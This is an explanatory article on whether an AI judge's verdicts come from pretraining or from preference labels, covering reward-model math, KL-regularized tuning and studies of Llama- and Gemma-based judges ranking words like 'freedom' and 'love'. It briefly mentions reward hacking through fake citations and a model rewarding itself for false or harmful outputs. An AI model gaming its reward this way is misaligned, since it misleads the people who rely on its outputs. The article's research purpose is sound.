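# How much of an AI judge's verdict comes from pretraining rather than preference labels

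## What an AI judge is, and what it means for a verdict to come from pretraining

An AI judge is a language model that scores answers or chooses between them. Judges grade chatbots on benchmarks and filter training data. They also supply the reward when a developer trains a chat model by reinforcement learning, so a judge's tendencies can pass into other models. Most judges are either reward models or prompted judges. A reward model is a language model fine-tuned on preference labels, which are records of which of two answers a person or another AI preferred. It gives each answer a single number. A prompted judge is a general chat model prompted to grade or compare answers.

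Both kinds of judge start out as ordinary language models, and that earlier training can affect their verdicts. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama rank words about achievement and freedom relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma lean towards words about love and friendship. Researchers have reported other tendencies in judges, involving politics, dialect, answer length and familiar wording. Each of these may come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, or from later training.

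### From pretraining to a score

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large text corpus. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it might follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Instruction tuning then trains the model, still by next-token prediction, on example requests with good answers. Developers usually count only the answer tokens in the loss. After this stage, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

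The amount of data varies widely between recipes. Lambert describes InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that set the pattern, as using about 10,000 instruction examples. Its reward model then started from the instruction-tuned checkpoint and learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, uses about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by a small round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Other companies' models, such as GPT-4o, wrote most of Tülu 3's instruction examples. GPT-4o had already had preference training, so even instruction tuning can pass on to a model tendencies that began with someone else's preference labels.

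Developers make a reward model by copying a language model and training the copy on labelled preferences (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, 2024). They replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small linear head, which computes a single number as a weighted sum of the model's internal state at the last token of the answer. The head adds perhaps a few thousand weights to a model of several billion. All the other weights come from the starting model, the checkpoint where the judge's training begins. Preference training then adjusts them, commonly in a single pass through the labels.

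The standard training objective rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model gives A an 82% chance of being the preferred answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer labelled as preferred. If that answer is A, the loss is about 0.20 and training changes the scores little. If it is B, the loss is about 1.70, and training narrows the gap between the scores and eventually puts B ahead.

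Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would have given the same 82%, because only the difference between scores counts, and only for answers to the same prompt. The labels therefore leave the general level of the scores open. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that a reward model could in principle add any constant to the scores of all the answers to a given prompt. Yet they found the levels fairly regular. A simple linear predictor using only the prompt accounted for 46% to 59% of the variation in the average reward that five chat models earned from one reward model. They expect such regularity to come from the reward model being a fine-tuned language model, though they call their more detailed explanations speculation. One of these is that the labels penalize refusals whatever the prompt. Still, the judge's scores show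 a regularity that the training objective did not require.

A prompted judge needs no further training. The prompt that Lambert reproduces from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, is an instruction to compare two answers, ignore their length and order, and finish with a letter for the winner. Preference labels can still affect the verdict, because the model's maker normally used them to turn it into a chat assistant. Outsiders can seldom inspect those labels, let alone replace them, so the origin of a prompted judge's tendencies is harder to establish than that of a reward model's.

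### Two meanings of "base model"

Much of the literature discusses the question in terms of the judge's "base model", which is an ambiguous phrase. Lambert uses it to mean a model that has only been pretrained. Many papers on judges use it for whatever checkpoint the judge started from, which is often a chat model that has already been through instruction tuning and its developer's own preference training.

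In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 "base models" that were all chat models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use the phrase "post-trained base models" in *RewardBench 2*, which is a contradiction if "base" strictly means pretrained only. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, although they examined the pretrained versions separately. It is not always possible to find out what training such a checkpoint has had. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), which compares 14 pairs of pretrained and finished models, notes that the makers do not fully disclose their recipes and treats the mix of instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning as unknown.

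A "base model effect" in this looser sense may therefore combine the effects of pretraining, instruction tuning and an earlier set of preference labels. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from several checkpoints that all descend from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and their results give an idea of how much the later stages can matter. Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, was 72.9% starting from the pretrained model, 83.2% from Meta's own chat version, and 84.2% from the Tülu 3 checkpoint taken straight after instruction tuning. The last two are relative gains of 14% and 15.5%, with pretraining held constant. The paper's headline result is a similar gain, at most about 14%, from replacing Llama with the best chat model of similar size from another family. The later stages might affect a judge's politics or taste for long answers differently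 from its accuracy, but these results show that a gap between two chat models is weak evidence about pretraining.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that its main tests use open models because companies that sell access to closed models offer no pretrained version for comparison. Without one, nobody can tell whether a result comes from later training or from the particular model. The Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families are more useful because their developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training.

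### What would change under a swap?

No percentage of a single verdict can be assigned to pretraining, because the starting model and the labels act together. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a genetics paper first published in 1974, illustrates the problem with two men building a wall. When both men lay bricks, counting each man's bricks shows how much of the wall is his work. When one man does all the bricklaying and the other only prepares mortar, measuring the quantity of each material can't show how much of the wall is due to either man.

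We can find out what would change if we swapped the starting model and kept the labels, or kept the model and swapped the labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* applies the same idea to a tall student and a short one in a thought experiment. Each student is cloned, and each clone grows up in the other student's environment. The clones' heights could match their genes, match their environments, or fall somewhere in between. Nobody can run this experiment on people, but it is routine with reward models because a developer can copy a checkpoint exactly and train it on any labels.

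In this invented example, training two starting models, A and B, separately on each of two sets of preference labels produces four judges. The numbers are the percentage of pairs in which each judge prefers the longer answer.

| Invented data | Label set 1 | Label set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 |

The average of the four is 60. Model A's judges average 65 and model B's average 55, so each model is 5 points from the overall average, and the variance due to the model is 5 squared, or 25. The label sets also average 65 and 55, so the variance due to the labels is also 25. The total variance is 50, and each factor accounts for half of it.

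Suppose a third label set replaces label set 2, and under it model A's judge prefers the longer answer 50% of the time and model B's 40%. The models are still 10 points apart and still contribute 25. The label sets now average 65 and 45, so they contribute 100. The model's share has fallen from a half to a fifth, although neither model has changed. In both versions, swapping A for B changes how often the judge prefers the longer answer by 10 points, which is a good reason to report effects in points and to be careful with percentage shares.

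Lewontin argued that how variance divides among causes depends on which genotypes and environments happen to be in the population. Public reward models are a similarly uneven population. Ahrabian and colleagues found that in December 2024 more than half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard came from Llama 3 models. In a survey of those entries, the starting model would tend to account for a small share of the variance because the starting models varied so little.

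When the two factors interact, the effect of the model depends on the labels, so no single number describes it. Suppose model B's judge under the original label set 2 had come out at 60 instead of 50. Swapping the models would then make a difference of 10 points under label set 1 and none under label set 2, and the variance would split equally between the model, the labels and their interaction. Lewontin preferred to report the whole table of outcomes. Philosophers still disagree about how widely his criticism applies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several who defend some causal or explanatory use of heritability. Part of that dispute concerns whether interactions are large enough to matter, which an experimenter can check for reward models by measuring every combination of model and label set.

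The swap also depends on what "base model" means. If A and B are chat models, the 10-point difference between them reflects all their training before the judge's own labels were used, not pretraining alone. And if an AI produced the labels, part of the effect attributed to labels in the table may come from that AI's pretraining.

### Differences between judges and tendencies they share

This arithmetic explains only the differences between judges. In the first invented table, the four judges prefer the longer answer 60% of the time on average, 10 points more than an even split, and the arithmetic doesn't explain those 10 points. They could come from something in the pretraining of both models or from something in both label sets.

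*Heritability: Five Battles* points out that genes cause people to have two arms, but the number of arms can have low heritability because it hardly varies. Similarly, if every pretrained model favoured fluent, standard English, swapping one for another would leave that preference in place, and the experiment would show no effect of the model. A null result from a swap therefore can't rule out pretraining as the source of a preference, because it shows only that the models compared do not differ on that point.

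There is good evidence that AI judges have a lot in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, more so when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated between providers as within one, which suggests that much of what judges share is not specific to one company's models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of how wordy a model was had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for human raters, and warns that averaging over a panel of judges leaves such common biases untouched.

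Tendencies that judges share may not come from pretraining, because judges can overlap in their instruction data, preference data and labeling conventions as well as their pretraining corpora. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge made errors in the same places. It lists shared training priors among the possible causes, along with over-literal reading of the grading rules and disagreement among the human raters, but its data were not enough to separate them. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds that models may also agree because each reasoned its way to the same answer, or because the test questions leaked into their training text. To trace the source of a shared tendency, researchers need to compare the finished judges with another model, such as the same model before it saw any labels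 or one with a different pretraining corpus.

Researchers have studied where verdicts come from by working out in theory what preference training can change, comparing judges built on different language models, swapping labels and random seeds, and measuring the same model at successive stages. They have also audited the labels, tested whether judges favour text to which they assign high probability, searched training corpora for political leanings, probed judges' internal activations, and traced verdicts to individual training examples.

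## Why training on preference labels can leave earlier tendencies in place

The training objective lets preference labels directly correct a reward model only where the two answers in a pair differ. This is the simplest reason to expect a judge to keep some of its starting model's tendencies.

### Labels act on differences within a pair

Let h be the network's internal state at the last token of an answer, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer together. The linear head's score is r = w·h + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If A is the labelled winner of a pair and B is the loser, the gap between their scores is w·(h_A − h_B), because b cancels. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a linear Bradley-Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two sets of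 features.

One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

change in w = η (1 − p) (h_A − h_B)

where η is the learning rate and p is the probability the model already gave to the labelled winner. Suppose one of the numbers in h records British or American spelling, and the two answers match on spelling in every pair. That entry of h_A − h_B is then always zero, and no quantity of labels will move its weight. Things are different if spelling varies within pairs and the labelers simply don't care about it. A weight on spelling would then make the model's predictions worse, so training pushes the weight towards zero. A tendency is safe from correction when the pairs contain no contrast, which is a stronger condition than the labelers being indifferent.

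Comparing answers to the same prompt leaves out many contrasts. Both answers to a Spanish question are usually in Spanish, so these pairs carry little information about how Spanish answers should score against English ones. Sun and colleagues argue that the two answers need not share a prompt, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and so are easier to label correctly. Pairs from different prompts would also supply contrasts in language and topic.

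The same algebra shows how a label affects answers that nobody compared. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive the change in a new answer's score after one training pair, assuming that h stays fixed:

change in r(new) = η (1 − p) h_new·(h_A − h_B)

A new answer's score rises if its representation aligns more closely with the winner's than with the loser's. The labels determine which differences between winners and losers enter the formula, and the starting model determines which other answers resemble those differences.

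Razin and colleagues wrote four answers agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and trained small reward models to prefer agreement. The models then ranked paraphrases perfectly, even though these used quite different words. The researchers also fitted a direction in the models' representations that separated the original agreeing and disagreeing answers. This direction ranked the paraphrases correctly in all cases for instruction-tuned models and in about 97% of cases for models with pretraining only. For this easy contrast, at least, pretraining had already supplied nearly all of the structure that let the models generalize from the original answers to the paraphrases.

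### A new head on an old representation

The head of a reward model is usually new, so it starts with no opinions of its own to pass on. Anything inherited has to come through h. (A prompted judge also keeps the language model's original output layer, which gives it a second route.)

For example, suppose two starting models, A and B, each represent helpfulness as one direction in h and warmth as another. The cosine between the two directions is 0.6 in model A and 0.1 in model B (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). We train a reward model from each on the same pairs, which differ in helpfulness but never in warmth. The weights grow along the helpfulness direction until one unit of helpfulness adds 1 point to the score. One unit of warmth then adds 0.6 points in model A's judge and 0.1 in model B's.

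When two answers are equally helpful but one is a unit warmer, model A's judge gives the warmer answer a 65% chance of being preferred, and model B's gives it 52%. Nobody labelled answers for warmth, so training did not directly correct how much weight the judges gave it. Training still changed that weight indirectly, because the models did not represent warmth separately from helpfulness.

More pairs of the same kind would not remove this effect. Razin and colleagues prove that if h is fixed and the labels can be fitted perfectly, gradient descent converges to the direction of the shortest w that separates every pair by a set margin. Here that is the helpfulness direction, which still includes some warmth. Adding pairs of equally helpful answers that differ in warmth, with the warmer answer winning half the time, would help. In both models, some w gives 1 point for helpfulness and none for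 warmth, though in model A that w is 25% longer than before.

The representation can therefore contain a distinction without determining how much weight it should get. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a language model that reasons through a series of internal states. Those states contained information about whether the answer would be correct, but the researchers needed labelled examples to train a classifier to find it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored close to 1 on school mathematics and about 0.8 on programming.

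In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited only the head's weights w, not the representation h. They reduced the component of w along directions that track attributes such as length and confidence. Across five finished reward models, average accuracy on a set of hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, so a good part of the problem was in how the head used the representation. This does not show where the bias came from, since w could have picked up a length bias from labels that favoured long answers or from an overlap like the one between helpfulness and warmth.

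### Training that penalizes distance from the starting model

The standard reward-model loss has no term that holds the model near its starting point. The reinforcement learning that turns a language model into a chat assistant commonly does, which matters for prompted judges. For each prompt, the developer looks for the distribution over answers, π, that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) KL(π ‖ start)

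Here "start" is the model before this stage, usually an instruction-tuned one. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/start(y)) over answers y drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

To solve this, multiply the objective by β, which doesn't change where the maximum lies. It becomes the average under π of

log [start(y) · exp(β r(y)) / π(y)]

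Let Z be the sum of start(y)·exp(β r(y)) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z makes those products into probabilities, and the objective equals log Z minus the KL divergence between π and the resulting distribution. That divergence can't fall below zero, so the best π is the one that makes it zero:

tuned(y) = start(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z

The starting model's probabilities remain a factor in the solution. Suppose the starting model picks A 80% of the time and B 20% when judging a pair, and the reward for the verdict "B" is 1 point higher. With β = 1, the tuned model picks B only 40% of the time. With β = 2, it picks B 65% of the time. If two chat models train with the same reward and the same β, the penalty preserves the exact gap between their log-odds for the two verdicts. Real training only approximates this solution.

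Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = (1/β) [log tuned(y) − log start(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

In the example with β = 1, the log-ratio is about 0.70 for B and −0.30 for A, and the difference returns the original 1 point. A score computed this way is an implicit reward. (Many papers attach β to the penalty instead, in which case the log-ratio is multiplied by β.)

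Christian and colleagues apply the formula to pairs of models where neither was trained from the other, such as a Llama and a Gemma. They weight each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models so that junk tokens don't dominate. The result measures the difference between the models as the reward that would turn one into the other, whether or not any such training took place. Whatever the two models share cancels out, so a log-ratio between a chat model and its own pretrained version measures what the later stages changed and leaves out any inherited tendency that stayed the same.

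Implicit rewards also depend heavily on exact wording. When Razin and colleagues repeated their agreement test with reward models that score by log-ratio, the models ranked only about 2% of the paraphrases correctly. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning. They also prove that for one-token answers, again with h fixed, training never changes the difference in implicit reward between two tokens that are absent from the labels. The starting model's relative odds for those two tokens therefore stay the same, however long it trains on those labels.

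### Do pretrained logits already contain a reward?

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that pretraining on next-token prediction itself produces a latent reward model in any language model. They find it in the logits, the raw scores for each possible next token that the model converts into probabilities.

Their argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of an expert. Suppose a writer chooses each token with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the token's value, including the value of whatever it leads to later. Finding the Q that best explains a body of text is then a maximum-likelihood problem, and it turns out to be the same problem that next-token prediction solves. The logits can therefore serve as Q. The reward for a single token is its Q minus the value of the position it leads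 to. When these rewards are added up along an answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving (with the temperature set to 1)

reward(answer) = log-probability of the answer given the prompt + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so the better answer is the one to which the model assigns the higher probability.

The proof's weak point is its assumption about who wrote the training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the proof as assuming near-optimal expert demonstrations. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) derives a closely related identity, which also requires the log-probability to be an expert's. That assumption might be reasonable for carefully chosen instruction examples, but a pretraining corpus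 has millions of authors with different aims, including spammers and people who are wrong. A pretrained model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions is a good model of such text, so on this account the extra questions earn a high reward, even though the person asking wanted "Paris".

Li and colleagues show that, for answers of H tokens, the preference probabilities implied by their reward differ from the true ones by at most (H/2)ε, where ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context. Because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, the bound is informative for a 500-token answer only if ε is below 0.004, which is a demanding requirement for a worst-case error.

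The experiments look better than the bound. The untrained reward scored 70.2% on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, against 70.1% for the best of four trained judges. But the logits came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, so the score reflects its later training as well as its pretraining. The reward did best on chat and safety, which chat-model developers work on a great deal. Its verdicts also depended on the system prompt, so the logits don't contain one fixed set of values. On pairs reflecting academic preferences, it was right 77% of the time with an academic prompt and 30% with one about entertainment.

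In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) make a parallel argument about supervised fine-tuning. They also point out that summing log-probabilities favours short answers, because a token's log-probability is never positive. At a geometric mean probability of 0.5 per token, a 100-token answer scores about −69 and a 200-token answer about −139. They therefore subtract the log-probabilities of a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning, which turns the score back into a log-ratio. Raw log-probability is unlikely to explain why a judge favours long answers.

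In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build on the logit reward but object that it measures how likely a piece of reasoning is, not whether it is sound. They warn that training on it can amplify biases from pretraining. *Generalist Reward Models* acknowledges a similar risk that a model may reward itself for false or harmful outputs that fit its learned patterns.

I think the claim is best read as a theorem about imitation. A pretrained model ranks answers by their probability in the corpus, and calling that ranking a reward assumes that people wrote what they ought to have preferred. An ordinary reward model also doesn't have to use this ranking, because its developer has removed the layer that produces the logits, and during pretraining the state at the last token served to predict what comes after the answer.

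### The case for forgetting the starting point

Most of these arguments assume that h is fixed or that the labels leave out some contrast, and neither has to be true. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network, so each step also moves the winner's representation along w and the loser's the opposite way. If the labels include enough pairs in which the warmer answer is less helpful, training can separate the two directions, and model A's 0.6 may not last.

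Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural network that takes fixed representations of the answers as input will produce estimated differences in reward that converge to the true ones, wherever it started. The true reward has to be a smooth function of the representation, so the result doesn't cover anything the representation leaves out. Convergence may also be very slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks with the number of comparisons n as n^(−k/(k+d)), where d is the length of the representation and k depends on how regular the problem is. With k = 2 and d = 2,048, halving the bound takes about 2^1025 times as many comparisons. Real reward models obviously learn faster than that, but a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many labels are enough.

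There is some evidence that further training shifts a judge's biases. In the *BiasReducer* experiments, the better of two fine-tuning methods raised average accuracy on the hard pairs from 52.5% to 56.8%, about half the gain from editing the head. But when Razin and colleagues trained the whole network, their results still matched predictions that assumed h stayed fixed. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters.

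The factor (1 − p) in the gradient also limits forgetting. It is 0.18 for a pair that the model gets right with 82% confidence, and 0.01 at 99%. Once a judge fits its labels, further training on them therefore changes it little. Even if the weights are free to change, removing an inherited tendency requires labeled pairs on which that tendency leads to the wrong verdict.

### What more labels should do

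Suppose a developer trains judges from two starting models on the same growing set of labels. If a tendency persists because the labeled pairs lack the contrasts needed to change it, adding more pairs of the same kind should leave the gap between the judges roughly unchanged, while adding a modest number of pairs with the right contrast should shrink it. Under the overlap account, the size of the gap should also be predictable from the cosine between the two directions, measured before preference training begins.

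For chat models trained with a KL penalty, more labels should make the reward more accurate without closing the gap in log-odds between two models with different starting points. Weakening the penalty would not close it either, although with a weak enough penalty both models would pick the higher-reward verdict almost every time. If training can erase a judge's starting point, the gap should keep shrinking as varied labels are added, and full fine-tuning should close it faster than methods that restrict how the weights can change.

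Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma judges with a method that restricts changes to the weights, and found that the gap between the judges narrowed with more labels. The gap would narrow if the judges were forgetting earlier tendencies, but it would also narrow if the added labels covered contrasts missing from the smaller samples, because a larger sample from a varied dataset contains more kinds of pair. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the number of pairs fixed and varying only how many contain a particular contrast.

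## Reward models built on different language models

Christian and colleagues trained those judges because they wanted to explain a difference they had already seen between other developers' reward models. They had found it with a brute-force method that only works for very short answers.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, as the answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Sorting the tokens by score gave a complete ranking for each model.

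Exhaustive token search scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-token answer, so it finds the highest- and lowest-scoring of these answers without sampling or a shortlist written by researchers. Each token needs its own pass through the network. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, including word fragments, pieces of computer code and emoji. Scoring every two-token answer would take more than 16 billion passes for a Llama-based model.

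One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56, and "felicity" second. Various spellings of "love", "wonder" and "hope" followed closely. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "freedom".

The researchers also compared the token rankings of every pair of the ten models. Of the 45 pairs, 21 share a family. The choice of starting model accounted for 27% of the variance in how far the rankings differed (R² = .27).

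The 27% may partly reflect model size and benchmark performance, which both overlapped with family, so it shouldn't be read as the share that the starting model caused. On the leaderboard of January 2025, the Gemma-based models ranked 2, 3, 5 and 31, while the Llama-based models ranked between 10 and 20. The top three Gemma-based models were also the only models with 27 billion parameters, and no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion. The regression explained 80% of the variance once the researchers added leaderboard rank. The coefficient was 0.69 for rank and only 0.05 for the starting model, which was no longer significant at the 5% level. A model's rank may itself depend on its starting model, so this result doesn't rule out an effect.

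Reward models from the same family also differed a good deal from one another. The ten models scored more than 7,300 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors vote on pairs of Wikipedia topics. Five models scored "Unconditional love" highest, but one Llama-based model scored "Sports bra" highest and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

Other tendencies appeared in both families. Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this effect was significant in five of the ten models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". They suggest that the pretrained models' preference for common tokens may carry over into the reward. The models also ranked "Black people" at about 6,590 on average, against about 200 in the human vote. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of using preference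 labels to train the models to avoid harmful answers. The researchers could not test either explanation, because all ten models had been through both pretraining and preference training.

### Two word lists and 54 prompts

"Love" and "freedom" could have been quirks of one prompt or one pair of models, so for their 2026 paper Christian and colleagues wrote 27 versions of the question. These combined three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good"), three endings ("ever", "in the world", "of all time") and three ways of asking for a single word. They wrote another 27 prompts to ask for the worst thing.

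They also replaced their impressions of the top tokens with two word lists from psychology. The Big Two dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion, meaning relationships with other people (love, family, friendship). Many of its entries are stems such as "achiev*", which the researchers completed by hand because automatic completion turned "win*" into "winter". The other list, the second Moral Foundations Dictionary, has words for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers used only its words for virtues, not vices.

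For each of the same ten public reward models, the researchers recorded the median rank of each group of words under each prompt. On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative prompts, both differences reversed. The gap between the families was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the paper calls a medium effect. If the ranks in both families were normally distributed with the same spread, a random rank from the family with the higher average would be higher than a random rank from the other about 61% of the time.

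The negative prompts help check whether a reward model scores the word "love" highly whatever the question. If it did, it would also rank "love" high as an answer for the worst thing. A reversed ranking suggests that the score reflects what the word means as an answer.

| Words | Family that ranks them higher as the best thing | Family that ranks them higher as the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
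| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |
| Fairness | Llama | No significant difference |

Care was the only one of the five moral foundations for which the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based models reversed when the question changed from the best thing to the worst. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did on both questions, so it is hard to say that they value authority more. They may give higher scores to that kind of word, perhaps because of its frequency or formality. In their 2025 search, Christian and colleagues had already found tokens that scored well under both questions, such as "depends". The evidence for a difference in values is therefore good for agency, communion and care, and weak for the other four moral foundations.

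Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Christian and colleagues argue that the top tokens matter most because a chat model trained on the reward will learn to produce them. That is plausible, but they didn't train a chat model on these rewards to test this.

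### The same difference in the language models

If the reward models got this difference from their starting models, it should be visible before any reward training. The researchers took the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and measured the log-probability each assigns, as the answer, to the 82 nouns from the Big Two list that are a single token in both vocabularies. On positive prompts, the Llama model ranked agency words higher and the Gemma model ranked communion words higher, and this pattern reversed on negative prompts.

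They tested this pattern with an analysis of variance. Its F statistic compares the variation a pattern explains with the variation left over, and would be around 1 if the pattern were only noise. F was 58.3 for the chat models and 43.2 for the pretrained versions of the same two models, so the difference was already there before instruction tuning.

Both values are large, but they depend on what the test counts as an observation. Two models, two kinds of word and 54 prompts give 216 medians, and subtracting one for each of the eight group averages leaves the 208 degrees of freedom that the paper reports. The repeated observations are therefore prompts. The test is good evidence that the difference between these two models would hold if the question were reworded again, but it is not evidence about other Llama and Gemma models.

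To compare more models, the researchers used the weighted log-ratio from the previous section, which they call the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

MWLR = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. To use invented numbers, suppose "Freedom" has a probability of 0.01 under Gemma and 0.25 under Llama. The log-ratio is log 25, or about 3.22, and multiplying it by the average probability, 0.13, gives a weighted score of about 0.42. If a fragment of computer code has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a hundred million under Llama, its log-ratio is about 9.21, nearly three times as large, but its weighted score is only about 0.00000005.

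To test the formula, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with one of ten authority words, such as "obedience" or "hierarchy", and compared it with the original. Four of the eight candidate formulas ranked all ten words in their top ten. The mixture-weighted version was one of the two that held up best when the prompt format differed from the training format and, conveniently, swapping the two models only flips its sign.

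In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, just above the pair of asterisks that begins bold text. This result is stronger than those from the word lists because nobody chose the candidate words in advance, so the largest difference could have been on any token.

Next, the researchers compared every Llama 3 chat model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 chat model from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs. But the pairs come from only ten models, seven from Meta and three from Google, and the comparison covers one prompt and two words that the researchers had already noticed. It shows that the difference is consistent within these two families, but not how often any two families would differ this much.

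The gap between the two words also grew with model size, which the researchers see as a sign that the effect is robust. The growth could also come from how the score is calculated. For a fixed q, the score rises without limit as p falls. Measured against the same Llama 3.2 3B, the score for "Freedom" was 0.50 with Gemma 2 2B, 0.83 with the 9B version and 1.29 with the 27B version. Since the Llama side didn't change, the larger Gemma models must have given "Freedom" less and less probability. That would happen if they had the same preference for "Love" but put more of their probability on their top one-word answer.

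### Training matched judges

Public reward models differ in their labels and training settings as well as in their starting models. To hold labels and settings constant, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings for both. Every run used the Bradley-Terry loss, two passes through the labels in batches of 16, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. The labels came either from Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, or from samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a larger dataset that does not overlap with Skywork.

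The researchers saved a checkpoint of each judge every 1,000 steps and repeated the exhaustive search on each one. In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma judges was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four as the judges moved towards each other. The Gemma judge raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama judge raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". The ranks levelled off about a third of the way through training, leaving a gap between the two judges.

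The gap stopped closing a third of the way through the two passes, when the judges were still in the first pass and training on new pairs. This fits the idea that a tendency survives when the pairs lack the contrasts needed to correct it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a learning rate that falls during the run, as is common, would also flatten the curve.

The comparison of finished judges suggests a larger role for the preference labels. The gap between the judges shrank as the number of Unified Feedback pairs rose, and it had mostly closed at around 100,000 pairs. The Skywork judges fitted the same trend, so the researchers concluded that the quantity of labels mattered more than their source.

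The label-quantity ablation changes training length along with the number of labels. Every run made two passes over its data in batches of 16, so a judge trained on 13,000 pairs had about 1,600 updates and one trained on 106,000 had about 13,000. Training on the small dataset for 13,000 updates would show whether more varied labels or longer training closed the gap. Each condition also has only one finished judge per starting model, so the results don't show how much the gap would vary between runs.

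In an exploratory appendix, the researchers also tested a third family by training judges from Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These judges leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma's. The gap did not narrow during the Skywork run and, if anything, widened. Even the largest set of labels did not close the gap between Qwen and either of the other families.

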